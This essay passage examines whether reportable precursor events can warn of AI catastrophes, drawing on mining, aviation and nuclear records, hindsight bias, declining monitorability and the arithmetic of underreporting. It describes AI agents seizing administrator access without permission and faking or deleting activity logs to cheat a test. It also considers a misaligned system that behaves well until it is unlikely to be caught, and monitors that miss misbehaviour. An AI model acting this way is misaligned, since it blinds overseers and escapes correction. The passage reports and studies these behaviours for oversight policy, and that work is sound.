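The best evidence on the other side comes from mining. US mines must report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires lasting more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether events in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next.

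Each additional event without an injury raised the odds of a death by 8%, or by 2% after Yorio and Moore adjusted for the mine's working hours and injuries. At 2% each, ten additional events would raise the odds by about 22%. After the same adjustment, each permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%, but ordinary injuries, which led to a few days off work or needed medical treatment, no longer predicted deaths. Whether the triangle appeared also depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted injuries by severity.

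This doesn't prove that the roof falls and the deaths had the same causes, since a badly run mine may have more roof falls and also more fatal vehicle accidents. But dangerous events on a legal list predicted deaths when ordinary injuries did not, which is encouraging for early warning.

Manuele thinks that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. A gas leak, for example, can warn of an explosion. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to energy is probably access to computer systems. An agent gaining administrator control without permission is much stronger evidence that an agent could take over a company's servers than a chatbot giving a thousand wrong answers about history. That favours choosing reportable events for what they could have led to, over counting everything that goes wrong.

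### Looking backwards from a disaster

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects the search for precursors. After a plane crash, investigators know what to look for, and in a large enough set of records they will nearly always find something like it. They have much less reason to examine flights that had the same problem and landed safely.

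A near miss can look like a more reliable warning after a disaster than it was beforehand. Suppose 1,000 companies run AI agents and 10 of them have a disaster. All 10 had the same kind of near miss the year before, but so did 190 of the others. Investigators who study only the disasters would find that a near miss preceded every one. A regulator who receives the reports in advance would see 200 near misses, only 5% of which precede a disaster. The reports are still informative, because a company that had a near miss has a 5% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for all companies.

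Real aviation and nuclear records also show many more dangerous events than major accidents. Planes and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times near Reagan National Airport in roughly the three years before the collision there. Twenty-six events from 1969 to 2005 had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage under US nuclear regulators' methods, and only Three Mile Island became a major accident.

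Hindsight also makes the people involved look more foolish than they were. Knowing that the Hugging Face breach followed makes the alert of 27 June look harder to dismiss than it did that day, but this only partly excuses OpenAI's mistake in letting the test continue.

To test whether warning signs predict serious incidents, researchers can start with the signs and track what follows, as Yorio and Moore did. The NRC's scores also help, because analysts base them on the safeguards that remained, not on what happened later. AI has no comparable record yet. An agency could start one with little effort by recording, for each report it receives, its estimate of the chance that the same cause will lead to a serious incident within a year, then checking whether one occurred.

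### Why AI might fail without warning

Unlike mines and airliners, AI systems may change quickly or try to avoid inspection, so a catastrophe could occur without any reportable events before it.

**Abrupt gains in capability.** A small improvement in an AI system can turn a hopeless attempt into a likely success. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and an agent completes each one with probability 0.6. It completes the whole attack with probability

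0.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.006

If the next model completes each step with probability 0.9, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about 0.35. A moderate improvement at each step has made the attack nearly 60 times as likely to succeed. A regulator who looked only at completed attacks would see almost none and then a great many.

Failed attempts could provide the warning, because failed break-ins usually leave traces. If the weaker agent attempts the attack at all, it fails more than 99% of the time. However, about two-thirds of its attempts would end at the first or second step, where they might look like ordinary errors. A reporting trigger that requires a successful intrusion would miss nearly all of the agent's attempts.

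**Waiting for a chance to succeed.** An AI system whose goals conflict with its developer's might behave well for as long as it is likely to be caught misbehaving. If it acted on those goals and failed, the developer could retrain it or shut it down, so a system that understood this would have a reason to wait. This is the most serious objection to the claim that reportable events would come before a catastrophe, because the first visible event might be the catastrophe itself.

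The usual reply is that weaker systems may try and fail first. To wait successfully, a system has to conceal its goals and judge its own chances of success, and early systems would probably be bad at both. The agents in the Hugging Face incident partly fit this description. They put a lot of effort into faking or deleting their activity records but succeeded only on a small scale.

That is decent evidence that clumsy deception comes before skilled deception, but much weaker evidence about patience, because those agents were trying to cheat on a test, not waiting for a better moment. The developer's response can also make the warning less useful. If it trains the next model until the visible misbehaviour stops, it may have removed the cause or only the part it could see. Both a safe system and a patient one could have a long record of good behaviour, so the record alone cannot show which kind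 it is.

If a million agents ran on the same model, a software update or a widely shared message could make them all malfunction at once. The catastrophe could come minutes after the first failure, too soon for even a 24-hour reporting deadline to help.

Running many copies of an agent makes rare, random faults easier to detect. If a fault occurs once in ten million tasks, one agent doing ten tasks a day would take about 2,700 years on average to reveal it, while a million such agents would reveal it about once a day. Copies give poor warning of faults that affect many of them at the same time. Developers can reduce this risk by updating a few agents first, but that doesn't protect against a message that reaches them all.

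A person can misuse a model to help make a weapon without the model ever malfunctioning. The federal definition of a control incident excludes such cases because someone instructed the system. Attackers do practise, and a developer may see refused requests or a series of suspicious accounts. These can be real precursors, but they would rarely trigger a reporting requirement in the EU or the US states before someone was hurt. If the attacker uses a downloaded model, the developer sees none of this activity.

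### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Even when precursors occur, someone has to detect them, and this may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

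The institute published its results on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

This matters because developers rely heavily on AI monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and noted that every known oversight method misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI introduced this kind of monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, but it may work less well on later models.

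As with voluntary aviation reporting, a fall in reports does not necessarily mean that fewer events occurred. If reportable events rise from 100 to 160 a year while the share that monitors catch drops from 70% to 35%, the number that can be reported falls from 70 to 56.

Some detection methods do not require understanding the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers also use traditional security and network monitoring, and Hugging Face caught the intrusion without access to the agents' reasoning. These methods work best after an agent has acted on a computer system, which leaves less time to react than detecting its plan would.

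### Five chances to notice

A catastrophe might have several precursors, and one successful warning could be enough. With the invented probabilities used earlier for detection, definition, reporting and action, a single precursor that occurs has a 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9.45% chance of leading to an effective warning.

With five independent precursors, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.0945)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.39

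This is a big improvement on 9.45%, but the catastrophe still arrives without an effective warning about three times out of five.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a narrow law excludes every event of the same kind, and a monitor that cannot detect a certain trick will probably miss it every time. The table keeps the odds for each precursor the same and changes only what the five have in common.

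| What the five precursors share | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% |
| The definition covers all of them or none | 25% |
| The same, and the monitors also detect all or none | 20% |
| All four steps succeed or fail together | 9% |

In the second row, adding precursors hardly raises the figure, and even a hundred could not bring it above 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the law covers none of them. Widening the definition so that it covers each precursor with probability 0.9 would raise the independent figure from 39% to 81%. Halving the chance of detection, from 0.7 to 0.35, would lower it from 39% to 21%.

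Precursors are hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. For this calculation, five repeats of one fault are worth much less than five different faults, because whatever hid the first is likely to hide the rest.

### What a year without reports proves

Suppose the authorities in a state receive no reports for a year. If reportable events happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of receiving none is

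P(no reports) = e<sup>−nq</sup>

where *n* is the number of reportable events expected in the year and *q* is the share that someone detects and reports. With three expected events and perfect reporting, silence has a probability of about 5%. It would then be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower than three. With only one expected event, silence has a probability of 37%, which Hallowell and colleagues also show for construction injuries, and it proves very little.

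All of this depends on *q*, the share of reportable events that are detected and reported. If 70% of events are detected and 90% of those are reported, *q* is 0.63, and a year with three expected events has a 15% chance of producing no reports. If *q* is only 0.2, that chance rises to 55%.

Underreporting greatly changes what a regulator should conclude from a year without reports. Suppose an official thinks reportable events are equally likely to average three a year or not to occur at all. If every event would be reported, a year without reports should lower the official's estimate of the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 5%. If each event has only a 20% chance of being reported (*q* = 0.2), the estimate should fall only to about 35%.

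A year without reports is even less informative when the definition of a reportable event is narrow. California's triggers mostly require an injury, so the expected number of reportable events may be very small. If it is 0.1 a year, the chance of a year without reports is at least 90% however well or badly companies report, and such a year reveals almost nothing about thefts of model weights or escapes from tests. McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk* quotes a researcher making a similar point about aviation, where a year without deaths does not mean that flying is risk-free.

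Regulators could learn more from an absence of reports if they measured how often incidents reach the person responsible for reporting them. A developer could plant harmless test incidents in its logs without telling the monitoring team, and an auditor could count how many reached that person. If 18 out of 20 did, a year without reports would be reassuring. The auditor would have to vary the tests, because a team that catches 20 copies of a familiar incident may still miss a new kind.

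### Reading phases and patterns in incident data

Some researchers accept that the data will stay incomplete and ask what officials can still learn from them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* sorts each type of AI incident into one of six phases, much as health agencies did with outbreaks during the COVID-19 pandemic:

1. no incidents observed yet;
2. rare;
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls;
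4. common and uncontrolled;
5. common but partly controlled;
6. rare because controls work.

In the first phase, nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened. The third phase is the most useful for warning because it requires incidents to increase faster than use of the system.

The researchers tried the method on 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, taken from a database based mainly on news reports. They could check it against better data, because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. They concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the risk, but that experts who combined them with their own knowledge could make a useful judgement about the phase.

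The delays are a problem for early warning. The self-driving incidents took 170 days on average to enter the record, while only about 46 days passed between the first sign OpenAI's staff noticed and the Hugging Face breach. The database also had no incidents in 57% of the months, though some of those months may have had crashes that newspapers didn't cover. Phases suit harms that build up over months or years, such as deepfake fraud. If a type of failure went straight from the first phase to a catastrophe, this method would have no intermediate incidents to analyze.

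Researchers who study escalation try to determine which single events or groups of events should trigger an immediate response. Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten incidents, grouping events that shared a root cause. With this grouping, the framework escalated two cases that it would have missed by assessing each event separately. In one, an AI tool produced sexual deepfakes at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Together the images met the severity threshold, though hardly any would have met it individually.

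The same approach might have helped with the early signs at OpenAI. Each was fairly easy to dismiss, but together they showed the same behaviour becoming more serious. But a regulator can group events only if companies report the minor ones, and current reporting triggers exclude most of those.

Gomez and colleagues also say officials should act without waiting for harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The theft of a highly capable model's weights could easily meet all three conditions. An agent that accesses a forbidden server but does nothing there is much harder to judge, because the judgement depends on how likely severe harm was, and there is still no reliable way to estimate that for AI.
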